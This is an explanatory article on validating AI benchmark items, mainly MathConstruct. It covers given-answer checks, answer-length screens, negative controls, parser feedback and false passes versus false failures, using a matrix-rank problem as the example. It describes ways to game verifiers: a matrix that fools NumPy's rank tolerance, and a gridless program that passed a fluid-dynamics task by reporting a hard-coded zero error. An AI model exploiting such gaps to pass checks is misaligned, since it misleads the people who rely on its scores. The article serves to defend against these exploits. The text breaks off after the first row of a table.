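# Automated checks for benchmark validity: solvability when the answer is supplied, answer length, and brute-force shortcuts

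## What a benchmark item consists of and how its score can mislead

A benchmark for artificial intelligence is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers run a system on all of them and treat the percentage it gets right as a measure of some ability, such as doing mathematics or repairing software. These scores also influence research. A neural network's win over its rivals on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

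A benchmark score can mislead partly because of faults in individual items. An *item* is one question or task together with everything needed to pose and score it. A capable system can fail an item because the scoring program has a bug, and a weak system can pass by a method that the item's writers didn't anticipate. Benchmark builders have automated some of the search for both faults.

### A matrix problem and its parts

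The International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC, 2012) asked for the smallest possible rank of an n × n matrix with zeros on its main diagonal and strictly positive numbers everywhere else. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of fixed rows needed to build all its rows by scaling and adding. For n ≥ 3, the answer is 3.

A version better suited to a benchmark asks for the matrix itself: find an n × n matrix of rank at most 3 with zeros on the diagonal and positive numbers elsewhere. One solution puts (i − j)² in row i and column j. For n = 4 its rows are (0, 1, 4, 9), (1, 0, 1, 4), (4, 1, 0, 1) and (9, 4, 1, 0). The entry is zero exactly when i = j, and a nonzero square is positive, so only the rank needs an argument. Expanding the square gives

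a_ij = (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j².

In row i, the first term contributes i² times the row (1, 1, …, 1), the second contributes −2i times the row (1, 2, …, n), and the third contributes the row (1, 4, …, n²). Every row of the matrix is therefore a linear combination of the same three rows, so the rank is at most 3, however large n is.

The contest also required a proof that no smaller rank is possible, which the benchmark version omits. The proof is short. Suppose some combination of the first three rows, with coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃, gives zero. In the first column, row 1 has a zero and rows 2 and 3 have positive entries, so c₂ and c₃ must have opposite signs or both be zero. The second and third columns impose the same condition on the other two pairs. Three nonzero numbers cannot all have opposite signs from one another, so at least one coefficient is zero, which makes the other two zero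 as well. The three rows are therefore independent.

To pose and score the other half automatically, a benchmark needs several parts. The *statement* is the text of the problem with n left as a symbol, and the *parameters* are the values that replace the symbols, such as n = 10. *Formatting instructions* tell the model how to write its answer, in this case as a matrix inside a box command in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The *reference answer* is the solution recorded as correct, here (i − j)². After the model responds, a *parser* extracts the matrix from the surrounding text and a *verifier* checks whether it is correct. The model sees only the statement, with its parameters filled in, and the formatting instructions.

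For the matrix item, the verifier checks the dimensions, that the diagonal entries are zero, that the other entries are positive, and the rank. It does not compare the response with the reference answer, which would reject other correct answers. The same expansion shows that, for any n distinct numbers x₁, …, x_n, the matrix with (x_i − x_j)² in row i and column j is also a correct solution.

### MathConstruct

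*MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark made up of items like this one. Its problems are solved with constructive proofs, which establish a claim by producing an object with the required properties, such as a matrix, a colouring of a board or a sequence of integers. Such objects suit a benchmark because they can be hard to find even when they are easy to check.

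They define an item (a "construction problem") as a triple (P, θ, V_θ). P is the symbolic statement, θ the parameters, and V_θ a function that takes any proposed object and returns 1 if the object satisfies the constraints and 0 otherwise. A correct solution is, by definition, any object for which V_θ returns 1. The main risk is that P and V_θ may not match, since P is a sentence in English, V_θ is a Python program, and nothing in the definition guarantees that they specify the same constraints.

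Team members with competition experience read through about 3,500 problems from the archives of 20 competitions. They immediately discarded the many that had no constructive part, including almost all of the geometry problems. The team kept 158 candidates based on four criteria. The construction had to make up most of the official solution. The space of possible objects had to be large enough to make a lucky guess improbable, so the team generally avoided problems whose answer is a single integer. The verifier had to be easy to write and feasible to run. Finally, the team preferred problems with parameters it could change. The same item with different parameter values is called a *variation*, and variations help distinguish a model that understands the general solution from one that remembers or guesses a particular case.

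Only about half of the problems originally required a single object as the answer, and the team adapted the others. If a competition problem required a proof that infinitely many objects exist, the benchmark item requires some large number of them. Problems about finding a maximum or minimum, such as the matrix problem, were changed to require an object that attains it, provided that finding the object was the hard part.

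After review and later corrections, 121 items remain, with 455 variations. AIMS Lab's *MathConstruct*, an entry in a Stanford database, records the same two numbers and a correct-or-incorrect score for each variation. The first release had 126 items, and the abstract by Balunović and colleagues in the conference proceedings gives 127. The benchmark has become less useful for testing strong models. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the 14 models in the main comparison, averaged 60.5%, and by September 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 82.0%. The procedure for checking the items does not depend on how hard they are for the newest model.

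### False failures and false passes

A *false failure* is a response scored as wrong even though the system did what the item is meant to test. A *false pass* is a response scored as right even though the system did not do this.

The matrix item can produce either. Balunović and colleagues print the code of its verifier in their appendix. One line rejects any matrix with a nonzero entry on the diagonal. A few lines later, a loop intended for the off-diagonal entries also covers the diagonal, and rejects the matrix if any entry is zero or less. As printed, the function rejects every matrix. This is probably a slip in the listing, since the paper's formula for V_θ exempts the diagonal and the team's unit tests (small programs that try the code on known cases) run the reference answer through the verifier. But if the benchmark had used such a loop, every model would have failed the item, and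 a reader of the scores would have concluded that the problem was very hard.

Some parameter values can produce false passes. At n = 2, the rank condition excludes nothing, because no 2 × 2 matrix has rank above 2, and the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) pass without any insight from the solver. The same holds at n = 3. The team generally excluded such degenerate cases, and the printed variation generator draws n between 6 and 20.

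They can also come from the verifier's arithmetic. The printed code computes the rank with NumPy, a numerical library for Python, whose rank function by default ignores singular values that are negligible compared with the largest one. Take n = 10 and a matrix with zeros on the diagonal, 10¹⁸ in one off-diagonal entry, and 1 everywhere else. Its true rank is 10, but NumPy returns 1, so the verifier would accept it even if the loop were fixed. A person is unlikely to write that matrix by accident, but a system that searches for anything the verifier accepts could find it.

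Authors disagree about which of these errors to call a false negative and which to call a false positive. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks for AI agents, uses "false negative" for a correct result that the grader marks as failed. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) calls the same error a "false positive", because it treats the verifier's finding that a response has not met a criterion as the positive result.

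In FrontierPhysics, nine of 168 runs, a little over 5%, were wrongly marked as failures. Finding them required manual review. The contributor of each task examined what the agent had done and wrote a report on why it failed, and reviewers then compared that report with the agent's record and output files. One source of the defects was that people engineer some verifiers and scoring rubrics to keep pass rates low, to the point where an expert's correct solution may fail.

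*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a project on reviving old software with coding agents, found 28 defects in its verifiers while building and auditing its test suite. Of these, 24 caused false failures and two caused false passes. The team had first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases. The ratio of 24 to two is weak evidence that false passes are rare, because passes usually look like good news and get less scrutiny than surprising failures.

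*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* reasons that a false pass inflates the score of a deficient system and can reinforce bad output if the verifier also supplies training rewards, while a false failure can lower a score or slow learning but does not reward bad output. The paper did not measure either effect. Its measurements do illustrate that a single overall score does not show the direction of a verifier's errors. Two of the verifiers it compared had overall scores too close to separate, yet one wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria than the other on each pass through the tasks.

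### Construct validity

Even if every item is free of both faults, a benchmark can mislead if it tests a different ability from the one people take its score to show. Psychologists worked on this problem long before AI researchers did, for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Their term "construct validity", applied to a benchmark, means the degree to which the score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

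Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) scored answers at least partly by exact matching against a stored answer, which would mark most correct solutions to the matrix problem wrong. About a fifth (21.1%) required a structured output format such as JSON, which a model can get wrong even when it knows the answer.

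These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The percentages also don't cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Even if these figures are off by several points, close to half of the articles gave no evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

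A model that answers the matrix item with (i − j)² has found the construction but hasn't shown that it could prove rank 2 is impossible. A high score on MathConstruct is therefore better evidence that a model can construct mathematical objects than that it can prove theorems or reason mathematically in general. Checks on single items can't settle whether a score supports a particular claim, because that depends on which items the benchmark includes and how the claim is worded.

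### The three automated checks

Balunović and colleagues checked their items by hand and by machine. For the manual checks, each item's author wrote a function that computes a correct answer for any parameter value, along with unit tests for that function and for the verifier. The author also made sure that a person could solve the problem with pen and paper, and at least one other team member reviewed it.

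The team used three automated checks, each designed to detect one of the two faults. In the *given-answer check*, the team supplied the solution to a language model and confirmed that the model could then solve the item. The *length screen* flagged items for additional review if their reference answer exceeded 4,000 characters, because the score should not depend on the effort of writing out a long text. In the third check, a *code agent* (a language model that writes programs, runs them and reads the output) tried to solve each item by *brute force*, testing many candidates without using the idea that the item is supposed to require.

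| | Scored as right | Scored as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The system did what the authors wanted to test** | Correct pass | False failure: given-answer check, length screen |
| **The system did not** | False pass: code agent with brute force | Correct failure |

An item gets a *flag* for review when a check finds a possible flaw. The team could usually fix the problem by rewording the statement or changing the set of variations, and it discarded the items it could not fix.

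False failures are easier to look for than false passes. One correct answer can be enough to expose a false failure, at least for responses that resemble it, and item writers normally have one. To expose a false pass, they have to think of a wrong answer or an unintended route that the verifier accepts, and there is no limit to the candidates they could try. Balunović and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own unit tests, which ideally would confirm that the verifier rejects wrong solutions but can hardly cover all of them.

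## Checking that an item can be solved when the answer is supplied

A model that is given the answer to an item should get the item right. If it fails, the fault must lie in the instructions, the parser, the verifier, the reference answer or the model's copying, not in the difficulty of the problem. This is how the given-answer check finds false failures before anyone relies on the scores.

Balunović and colleagues concluded from success on every item that the formatting instructions are unambiguous and that the parser and verifier are "error-free". The check takes little effort and is worth running on any benchmark, but a pass supports a much narrower conclusion.

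### Running the check

For the matrix item with n = 10, the builder computes the reference answer, a matrix of 100 numbers. The prompt contains the usual problem statement and formatting instructions, followed by this matrix and a note that it is a correct solution. The model responds in the required format, and its response goes through the same parser and verifier as any other. Because the reference answer changes with n, each value of n needs its own runs.

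The form of the supplied answer affects what the check can find. If the prompt shows the matrix already typeset in LaTeX inside a box, the model can copy the box without using the formatting instructions, so the check will miss any that are unclear. A plain list of rows makes the model rely on the instructions. Letting the model repair its response can also hide unclear instructions. The main MathConstruct evaluation allowed up to two repairs of an unreadable response. A builder who allows repairs during the check should record first attempts separately, because a pass after a repair shows only that the model could follow the instructions with help from an error message.

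One run per item is too few. Suppose unclear instructions lead a model to use the wrong format one time in five. Five runs would all pass about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and getting that chance below 5% takes 14 runs. Adding a second model from another developer is probably more useful than the later repeats, because runs of the same model tend to interpret the instructions the same way. The verifier can run far more often, because it usually needs no model. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay on task design that draws on the agent benchmark Terminal Bench, asks for hundreds of reruns with no failures from causes such as crashes or short time limits.

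When a run fails, the builder can locate the fault by testing one component at a time:

1. Give the reference answer directly to the verifier, without the model or the parser. If the verifier rejects it, either the verifier or the reference answer is wrong.
2. Write the reference answer by hand in the required format and run the parser on it. If the parsed object differs from the original, the parser is at fault.
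3. Read the model's response. If it has the right matrix in an unexpected format, decide whether a careful person could have read the instructions that way. If so, rewrite the instructions. If not, the model made a mistake.
4. If the response has a different matrix, compare it with the one in the prompt. The model may have miscopied an entry, or it may have replaced the supplied answer because it found an error in it.

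The MathConstruct team read model responses in a web application that shows the problem statement, reference answer, model response, parser feedback and verdict side by side. The team found unclear problem statements, unclear formatting instructions, and correct solutions in formats that the parser couldn't handle.

This check can be run without a model. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *ComBench*, a benchmark of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, 50 of which require an explicit construction. They sent each reference construction to its verifier through the interface that later receives the models' submissions, and accepted the item only if the construction passed. A person then inspected the verifier, partly to see whether it was too strict. Failures are easier to trace in this version because a model can't have caused them. But it can't detect formatting instructions that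 models misunderstand, because no model has to follow them.

### What a pass establishes

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on training models to write formally verified programs, defines a verifier as *sound* if everything it accepts is acceptable, and *complete* if it accepts everything acceptable. These definitions help describe what the check covers. If A is the set of acceptable answers to an item and Z is the set of answers its verifier accepts, soundness means Z ⊆ A and completeness means A ⊆ Z. An error-free verifier has both properties, so Z = A.

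The given-answer check takes one member of A, the reference answer, and tests whether it belongs to Z. This catches gross faults, such as the loop in the printed matrix verifier that rejects every matrix, which would fail the check on the first run. Passing the check is weak evidence of completeness, because the matrix item has infinitely many acceptable answers and the check tries only one for each variation. It is no evidence of soundness, because a function that returns 1 for every input would pass on every item in the benchmark.

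In September 2025 the MathConstruct team announced that further verification had led it to drop five problems and correct the verifiers of another five. About 4% of the original 126 items therefore had a faulty verifier, even though the team had run all its checks. The team didn't report in the announcement whether these verifiers accepted wrong answers or rejected correct ones. The given-answer check can't detect the first kind of error, and it would have caught the second only if a verifier had rejected the reference answer.

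The reference answer is also an unusually easy test for the parser. Models often add unnecessary brackets, so MathConstruct's parser takes the expected depth of nested lists from the reference solution and tries to convert each response to that depth. A faithful copy of the reference answer already has the right depth, so the check gives little information about whether the parser can handle a correct answer that an independent solver formats differently.

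### Levels of help

A builder can give the model the final answer, the full method, or only a hint, and success means something different in each case. For the matrix item, the final answer is the table of 100 numbers. The full method is the instruction to put (i − j)² in row i and column j. A hint might be to look for a formula that makes every entry a perfect square.

| Supplied to the model | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
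|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Instructions, parser and verifier work for this answer | A fault in the item, or a copying error |
| Full method | The method leads to an accepted answer with a feasible amount of work | A fault in the item or the method, or too much work |
| Hint | The model can do the rest | Little, since the hint may not have been enough |
| Nothing | The item is solvable as posed, unless this is a false pass | Nothing definite |

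Balunović and colleagues probably supplied the final answer. The same paragraph of their paper applies the length screen to "our solution", which makes sense if the solution is a finished object rather than an explanation.

Supplying the method tests more than supplying the answer, because the model has to produce the answer itself. If the recorded answer contains an arithmetic error, a model that copies it will still pass. When the model follows the method instead, it will get the correct answer, and a verifier that compares responses with the recorded answer will reject it. That rejection gives the builder a reason to check both answers.

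Bercovich proposes a test of this kind for verifiers that only accept the author's own approach. The builder temporarily names the method and adds hints in the instruction, then checks whether an agent can produce an answer that the verifier accepts. If it can, the difficulty was in choosing the approach, and the verifier is fair "conditional on the method". If the agent still fails, the verifier needs a closer look.

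That condition limits the test, because a verifier can accept the named method and reject every other. The builder can address this by running the test again with a different method. For the matrix item, the builder could ask for the squared differences of the first ten prime numbers. The result is correct but differs from the reference answer, so a verifier that only stored (i − j)² would reject it. The second run is more informative because it tests a part of A that the author didn't start from.

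For tasks with a numerical passing threshold, *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends an "achievability probe", which checks whether the method prescribed in the specification can reach that threshold. Without this check, an agent could follow the specification exactly and still fail because the threshold requires more accuracy than the method can deliver.

Hints are useful for settling disputes. Reviewers of specialised tasks often complain that an instruction leaves something out, and the task's author replies that everyone in the field knows it. Bercovich suggests adding the disputed information and running the task again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew a one-sentence fact, and Bercovich considers it weak whether or not everyone in the field knows that fact.

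This criterion doesn't carry over well to competition mathematics. The matrix item also becomes easy after one sentence, because finding (i − j)² is nearly the whole problem. But a solver can discover that formula from the statement and check that it works, whereas a solver can't infer which of two file formats an author had in mind. An item that becomes much easier when a sentence is added is therefore faulty only if the solver couldn't have worked out that sentence.

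Solving an item when given the answer or the method does not show that it can be solved without them. Bercovich gives the example of an encryption task whose reference solution already has the key. A model given the decrypted text or a method that includes the key will pass, but the task may be impossible for a model given only the instructions. Bercovich addresses this by requiring task authors to be able to write out a complete path from the instructions to the accepted answer, using only the information available to the agent. Terminal Bench and similar benchmarks for coding agents can run such a path as a program.

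### Faults that survive a pass

The check cannot detect a wrong reference answer if the verifier grades against that same answer. Suppose the recorded answer to 17 × 24 is 398. A model that is given 398 and repeats it will pass, so the item passes the check even though every model that correctly answers 408 will be marked wrong. Finding such errors requires auditing the answer key.

MathConstruct is better protected than most benchmarks against wrong reference answers. Its verifiers test the problem's constraints without consulting the reference answer, so a wrong matrix would normally fail. This doesn't help when the same misunderstanding affects both the reference answer and the verifier. If whoever wrote the matrix item had read "positive" as "not negative", the all-zero matrix would have been a natural reference answer, and the verifier would have accepted it, so the given-answer check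 would have passed. The same risk exists in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, which grades some tasks against reference programs that the team wrote for the purpose. Comparing such a program with its own output can't reveal its mistakes.

Faults in the problem statement can also go undetected. Balunović and colleagues print a prompt in their appendix that calls a divisor d of a positive integer n "close" if √60 < d < 2√60, and asks the model to find an integer with exactly 60 close divisors. No such integer exists, because only eight whole numbers lie between the bounds, which are about 7.7 and 15.5. The intended condition was evidently √n < d < 2√n. The program that filled in the parameters may have replaced n with 60 by mistake, though the error may appear only in the paper.

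OpenAI's GPT-4o read the condition as √n without mentioning the difference, and its code returned 6,985,199,471,250. If a given-answer check supplied this number, a model would copy it, and a verifier written for the intended condition would accept it. The impossible statement would stay in the benchmark, and a model that correctly answered that the problem as written has no solution would get no credit.

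Benchmark builders can't count on models to object when a problem has no solution. *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*, an article in The Decoder, reports this finding from SOOHAK, a benchmark with problems written by 38 professors, 25 doctoral students and postdocs, and five International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. A model has even less reason to question a problem when the prompt includes a supposed answer.

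A model that objects to a flawed item can be marked wrong for it. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of the quality of mathematical proofs by language models, describes a geometry problem that had been rephrased confusingly. One solution correctly pointed out that the new wording had mistranslated a point from the original. Recovering the intended problem required an extra assumption, so the model judging the solution rejected it. A check that supplies only the final answer would not have exposed the faulty wording, because a model can copy the answer without assuming anything about the point.

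### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a deliberately wrong or empty answer that the verifier must reject. It tests soundness by confirming that an answer outside A is also outside Z. It catches a verifier that accepts everything, which would pass the given-answer check, while the given-answer check catches a verifier that rejects everything.

*Veritas* (2026), a system for generating verifiers for agent tasks, states in its instructions that a verifier must fail a candidate that does nothing, does the task wrong, fakes the result or completes only part of it. The verifier must also pass a correct candidate whatever its wording, order or format. The instructions forbid verifiers that are always true or always false, and code that hides a failed judgment by catching an error.

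The easiest control is to submit an empty answer. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* ran each task without an agent and confirmed that the untouched workspace failed every time. This excludes items that a system could pass by doing nothing. The check did not prevent a false pass in one of the benchmark's fluid-dynamics tasks. A program that simulates a fluid normally divides space into a grid and solves equations on it. A 134-line program with no grid instead evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported a hard-coded zero for a measure of numerical error. After someone renamed one output field, the program received full marks because the verifier graded a number that the program reported about itself.

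*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, tested whether its verifiers accept valid work and reject defective work. Task authors labelled the alternative and defective submissions before the verifiers ran, and a second annotator reviewed the labels without seeing the verifiers' output. This made it harder to explain away an inconvenient result afterwards. The verifiers accepted all 96 reference solutions in a random sample. They also accepted 80 submissions made with an alternative solver and five alternative designs, and rejected all 21 empty deliveries.

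The 85 alternatives are the most valuable part of this audit because they test correct answers other than the reference. The perfect score on reference solutions came after review and repair, so it doesn't show how often the original verifiers were wrong. The 21 rejections are also weak evidence. Even a random sample of 21 wrong submissions, all rejected, would be compatible with a false-pass rate of up to 13% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and these 21 are less informative than that because an empty delivery is about the easiest thing to reject. The audit also rejected reports that stated results without delivering the files, which is closer to what a system might try.

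Better controls resemble plausible mistakes. For the matrix item with n = 10, a builder could use four, each of which breaks a single constraint:

- The reference matrix for n = 9 has the wrong dimensions.
- A matrix with 1 in every position has a nonzero diagonal.
- The matrix with −(i − j)² in row i and column j has negative entries.
- The matrix with |i − j| in row i and column j has too high a rank. Its determinant is −2,304, so its rank is 10.

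The last is an answer that a solver might well propose, since it differs from the reference only in a missing square.

MathConstruct's verifiers return an explanation with each rejection, and the builder should read it. The printed verifier, with its faulty loop, would correctly reject the |i − j| matrix but give the false explanation that some off-diagonal elements are not positive. A builder who checked only the verdict would count this as a successful control and miss the bug.

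Problems with more than one answer also need an incomplete answer as a control, which the verifier should reject. *Grading the Graders* (2026) gives the example of an equation whose solutions are 0 and 2. A verifier that only substitutes each proposed value into the equation will accept "2" alone, because it doesn't check for missing solutions. This fault would go unnoticed if only the full reference answer {0, 2} were supplied. Comparing the proposed set with the complete set of solutions fixes it. The fault is easy to introduce when adapting competition problems that ask for every object of a certain kind, which were the source of 18 of MathConstruct's 121 items.

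### A rank test that accepts too much

Some faults pass all of these controls. For example, NumPy's rank function returns 1 for some matrices of rank 10, and correcting the loop would not fix this. The following calculation shows why. It uses the rank function in Balunović and colleagues' printed code, but the calculation is not theirs.

Let n = 10 and ε = 10⁻²⁰, and let the matrix have zeros on the diagonal, 1 in one off-diagonal position and ε in the other 89. All the off-diagonal entries are positive, so only the rank could disqualify it.

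To find the exact rank, start from the matrix with ε in every off-diagonal position. Its determinant is −9ε¹⁰, and the off-diagonal entries of its inverse are all 1/(9ε). Adding δ to one entry of an invertible matrix multiplies the determinant by 1 + δc, where c is the entry of the inverse in the transposed position. Here δ = 1 − ε, so the new determinant is

−9ε¹⁰ × (1 + (1 − ε)/(9ε)) = −ε⁹(1 + 8ε).

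This is tiny but not zero. The exact rank is therefore 10.

NumPy computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions, and counts those above a tolerance. According to NumPy's documentation, the default tolerance is the product of the largest singular value, the larger dimension of the matrix, and the relative precision of the number format (about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for ordinary floating-point numbers). Here the largest singular value is almost exactly 1 and the larger dimension is 10, so the tolerance is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵.

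Each of the other nine singular values is at most the Frobenius norm of the matrix with the entry 1 replaced by zero, which is √89 × 10⁻²⁰, or about 9.4 × 10⁻²⁰. This is more than 20,000 times smaller than the tolerance, so NumPy counts only one singular value and returns a rank of 1. The corrected verifier would therefore accept the matrix.

This is documented NumPy behaviour, not a bug. Floating-point errors usually give a matrix of exact rank 3 extra singular values slightly above zero, so without a tolerance the verifier would reject correct answers. According to the documentation, the default tolerance may also classify a matrix as rank deficient when its columns are only close to dependent. A stricter tolerance would not solve the problem, because a solver could choose an even smaller ε.

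Exact arithmetic fixes this. If the verifier stores the entries as fractions and finds the rank by row reduction, it makes no rounding errors and needs no tolerance. For matrices of at most 20 rows, the extra computation is negligible. The parser should convert the text directly into fractions. If it first converts 0.01 to a floating-point number, the stored value is slightly off, and an exact calculation on such values can give a correct matrix a rank above 3. Entries such as √2 can't be written as fractions, so the formatting instructions should ask for integers or fractions. This excludes some correct matrices but doesn't make the problem harder, since integer solutions exist for every n.

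The reference answer passes and the four controls fail with either method, so a builder will find this gap only by thinking about numerical rank or by letting a system search for matrices that the verifier wrongly accepts.

### Reviewers that read the solution

A model can also judge solvability by reading. *CODE2MATH* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that turns existing mathematics problems into harder ones. Its solvability agent receives the new problem, a proposed solution and the answer. The agent first looks for illegal values and contradictory conditions in the statement, and its instructions require it to model the constraints in Python. It then checks each step of the solution with code and looks for errors such as a missing case, a circular argument or division by a quantity that could be zero. It rejects the problem if it finds a single flaw, even if the problem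 has a different, valid solution.

The agent can catch faults that the given-answer check misses. If it modelled the impossible divisor problem as printed, rather than silently correcting it as GPT-4o did, it would find that no integer satisfies the conditions. But it doesn't run a parser or verifier, so it would approve a mathematically sound item even if the verifier rejected every correct answer. ComBench uses a model for a broader review, comparing the original problem, construction instruction, reference construction and verifier code to check that they still have the same mathematical goal. This can catch a mismatch between the statement and the code, but it can miss faults that appear only when the code is run.

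Guo and colleagues ran their system with five different models and used GPT-5.2 as an outside judge to check the problems their agent approved. The judge confirmed all 98 problems approved with Gemini 3 Pro, but only 74 of 90 with Kimi K2. Across the five models, it confirmed 432 of 477, or 91%. The agent runs on the same model that wrote the problem, so the spread suggests that some models are much worse than others at finding their own mistakes.

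Human auditors then checked 127 problems that GPT-5.2 had judged valid and agreed about 126. This is good evidence that approval from both models is reliable for problems of this kind, although the auditors also wrote the paper. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* reported a less reassuring result for a different model-based verifier, which judges whether a solution's reasoning is complete. The study inspected 17 cases in which the verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed. The verifier had wrongly accepted an incomplete solution in ten and had been too strict in two. Because these cases include only disagreements, they give no overall error rate, but they suggest that the verifier tends to fill in missing steps when a solution looks promising.

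The audit of CODE2MATH covers only approved problems. With Kimi K2, the solvability agent rejected an average of 5.7 candidates for every problem the system accepted, compared with about 0.5 with Gemini 3 Pro. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected problems were solvable. A builder who filtered a benchmark with such an agent would know that nearly all the remaining items were valid, but not how many valid ones the agent had removed or whether those were disproportionately hard.

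## Keeping answer format and answer length from deciding the score

A model can find the right matrix and still fail the item because the parser can't read its answer or because it makes a mistake in writing out one of several hundred entries. The given-answer check catches few of these failures. Builders mainly handle format through the parser and the messages it returns, and length by limiting the size of the reference answer.

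### How the MathConstruct parser reads an answer

The parser reads only the part of a response inside LaTeX's box command, and returns an error message if there is no box. It strips out formatting commands, such as those that resize brackets, and then classifies what is left. Balunović and colleagues distinguish five simple types (integers, decimals, fractions, text strings and LaTeX expressions) and two compound ones (lists and matrices).

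Lists are hard to parse because a comma can separate two elements or sit inside one. Given the response (1,2),(3,4), the parser cuts at the first comma and gets "(1", which is not a valid number, list or matrix. It therefore extends the piece to the next comma, gets "(1,2)", accepts that as the first element, and continues. This rule handles nested brackets, but it would split the number 1,000 in a list into the entries 1 and 000 unless the earlier clean-up removes the comma. For a matrix, the parser finds the LaTeX array, splits it at the line breaks and reads each row as a list. Finally, it adjusts the depth of the brackets and reports an error if it can't.

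One of the most common errors is an ellipsis. A model that has found (i − j)² might write the first row as 0, 1, 4, …, 81. A mathematician would accept this, but the verifier needs all the numbers, so the parser rejects any answer with dots in place of numbers. The model may also have used the dots because it couldn't work out the rest. Sending the answer back with an error message tests whether it can fill in the missing numbers.

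The team sorted failed responses into five categories: answers the parser couldn't read, answers that ignored the formatting instructions, responses with no answer, claims that no solution exists, and readable answers that break the problem's constraints. Claims that no solution exists made up 13% of the errors by QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. Such a claim is wrong if the item is sound, but it would be the best possible response to an item like the impossible divisor problem, so a builder should read these claims before counting them as failures.

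### Feedback from the parser and from the verifier

In the main evaluation, models received the parser's message and the formatting instructions again each time they had a chance to repair an unreadable response. These repairs raised o3-mini's accuracy by about 15 points, to 60.5%. That gain is about as large as o3-mini's lead over o1, which scored 44.9% with the same help, so giving feedback only to o1 could have erased the gap. Feedback did not make QwQ's answers easier to parse.

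In a separate experiment, o3-mini also received the verifier's messages, and its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 66.9%. The parser's and verifier's messages look much alike but carry different information. Suppose a model answers the matrix item for n = 10 with |i − j| in row i and column j, and omits the box. The parser reports that it found no box. It would report the same for a correct matrix, so the message gives no information about the mathematics. When the model adds the box, the verifier reports that the rank is 10, which is greater than 3. A working verifier checks the dimensions, the diagonal and the signs before the rank, so this message shows that the answer is wrong but those properties are fine, which makes squaring the entries an obvious next try.

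The item partly tests whether the model notices that the rank is too high. Parser feedback can fix a false failure, but verifier feedback can help a model pass an item it had rightly failed. Some of MathConstruct's verifier messages are very specific, such as one pointing out that the cube root of 27,274,396 is not an integer. Balunović and colleagues ran the experiment to find an upper bound for a model that writes its own verifier, and they call access to the real verifier unrealistic.

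The help can add much more than six points. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models could make moves on a puzzle board, check it for broken rules and correct themselves. This raised scores over direct answers by 4.8 points for a model with strong reasoning and by up to 30 points for models without it. Working with feedback is a useful ability, but scores obtained this way aren't comparable with scores for unaided answers.

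Parser feedback can also affect the score, because every new prompt gives the model another chance to work on the problem. Many first responses contained no answer, and Balunović and colleagues found that models often fixed this by trying again or making an educated guess. Some of o3-mini's 15 points therefore probably came from extra problem-solving. A builder can estimate how many by comparing responses before and after the repair. If a person can read the correct matrix in the rejected response, the repair corrected a false failure, but if that response had a different matrix or none, the model benefited from a second attempt.

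### Unreadable answers and model judges

Other researchers treat unreadable answers differently. *LONGREASONARENA* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long computations, counts every formatting error as a wrong answer. For *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of reasoning models on puzzles, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues analysed only the responses in the requested format.

How a benchmark handles unreadable answers can change the score considerably. Suppose a model gives 60 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 that the parser can't read. The score is 60% if the unreadable answers are counted as wrong, 75% if they are dropped, and between 60% and 80% if they are repaired. Dropping them is the riskiest policy, because a model may produce malformed answers mostly on items that are hard for it, and those items are then left out of its average. Whatever the policy, a benchmark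 should report the share of unreadable answers beside the score.

Bercovich argues that when an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field that should hold a plain number, the benchmark is measuring format compliance. Compliance may be worth measuring for software whose output goes straight into another program, but it should be scored separately.

A builder can also replace the parser with a language model that judges the response. Such a judge would correctly read "0, 1, 4, …, 81", but its mistakes are harder to predict. Bercovich describes a judge so strict that it called a task's instruction insufficient because one of the tests assumed that a person is shorter than three metres. The verifier in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* mostly erred the other way, by accepting incomplete proofs. A builder who uses a judge has to measure both kinds of error on responses people have labelled.

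For an item with a checkable answer, it is safer to use the language model only to convert the response into a list of numbers, and to check that list with the verifier's code. The model may still fill in an ellipsis or silently correct a mistake during the conversion, but comparing the converted numbers with those in the original response catches most of these changes.

### The 4,000-character limit

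The length screen flags any item whose reference answer exceeds 4,000 characters. One flagged item stayed in the benchmark because its answer has a shorter form in LaTeX, which the parser can read.

The exception points to a weakness of the screen, because the length of an answer depends on how one writes it. The following figures are for the matrix with (i − j)² in row i and column j, written with a space on each side of the LaTeX symbols that separate entries and rows, and without the commands around the matrix. The last column is based on an assumed 0.1% chance that a model gets each entry wrong, independently of the others.

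| n | Entries | Characters | Chance that every entry is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 448 | 90% |
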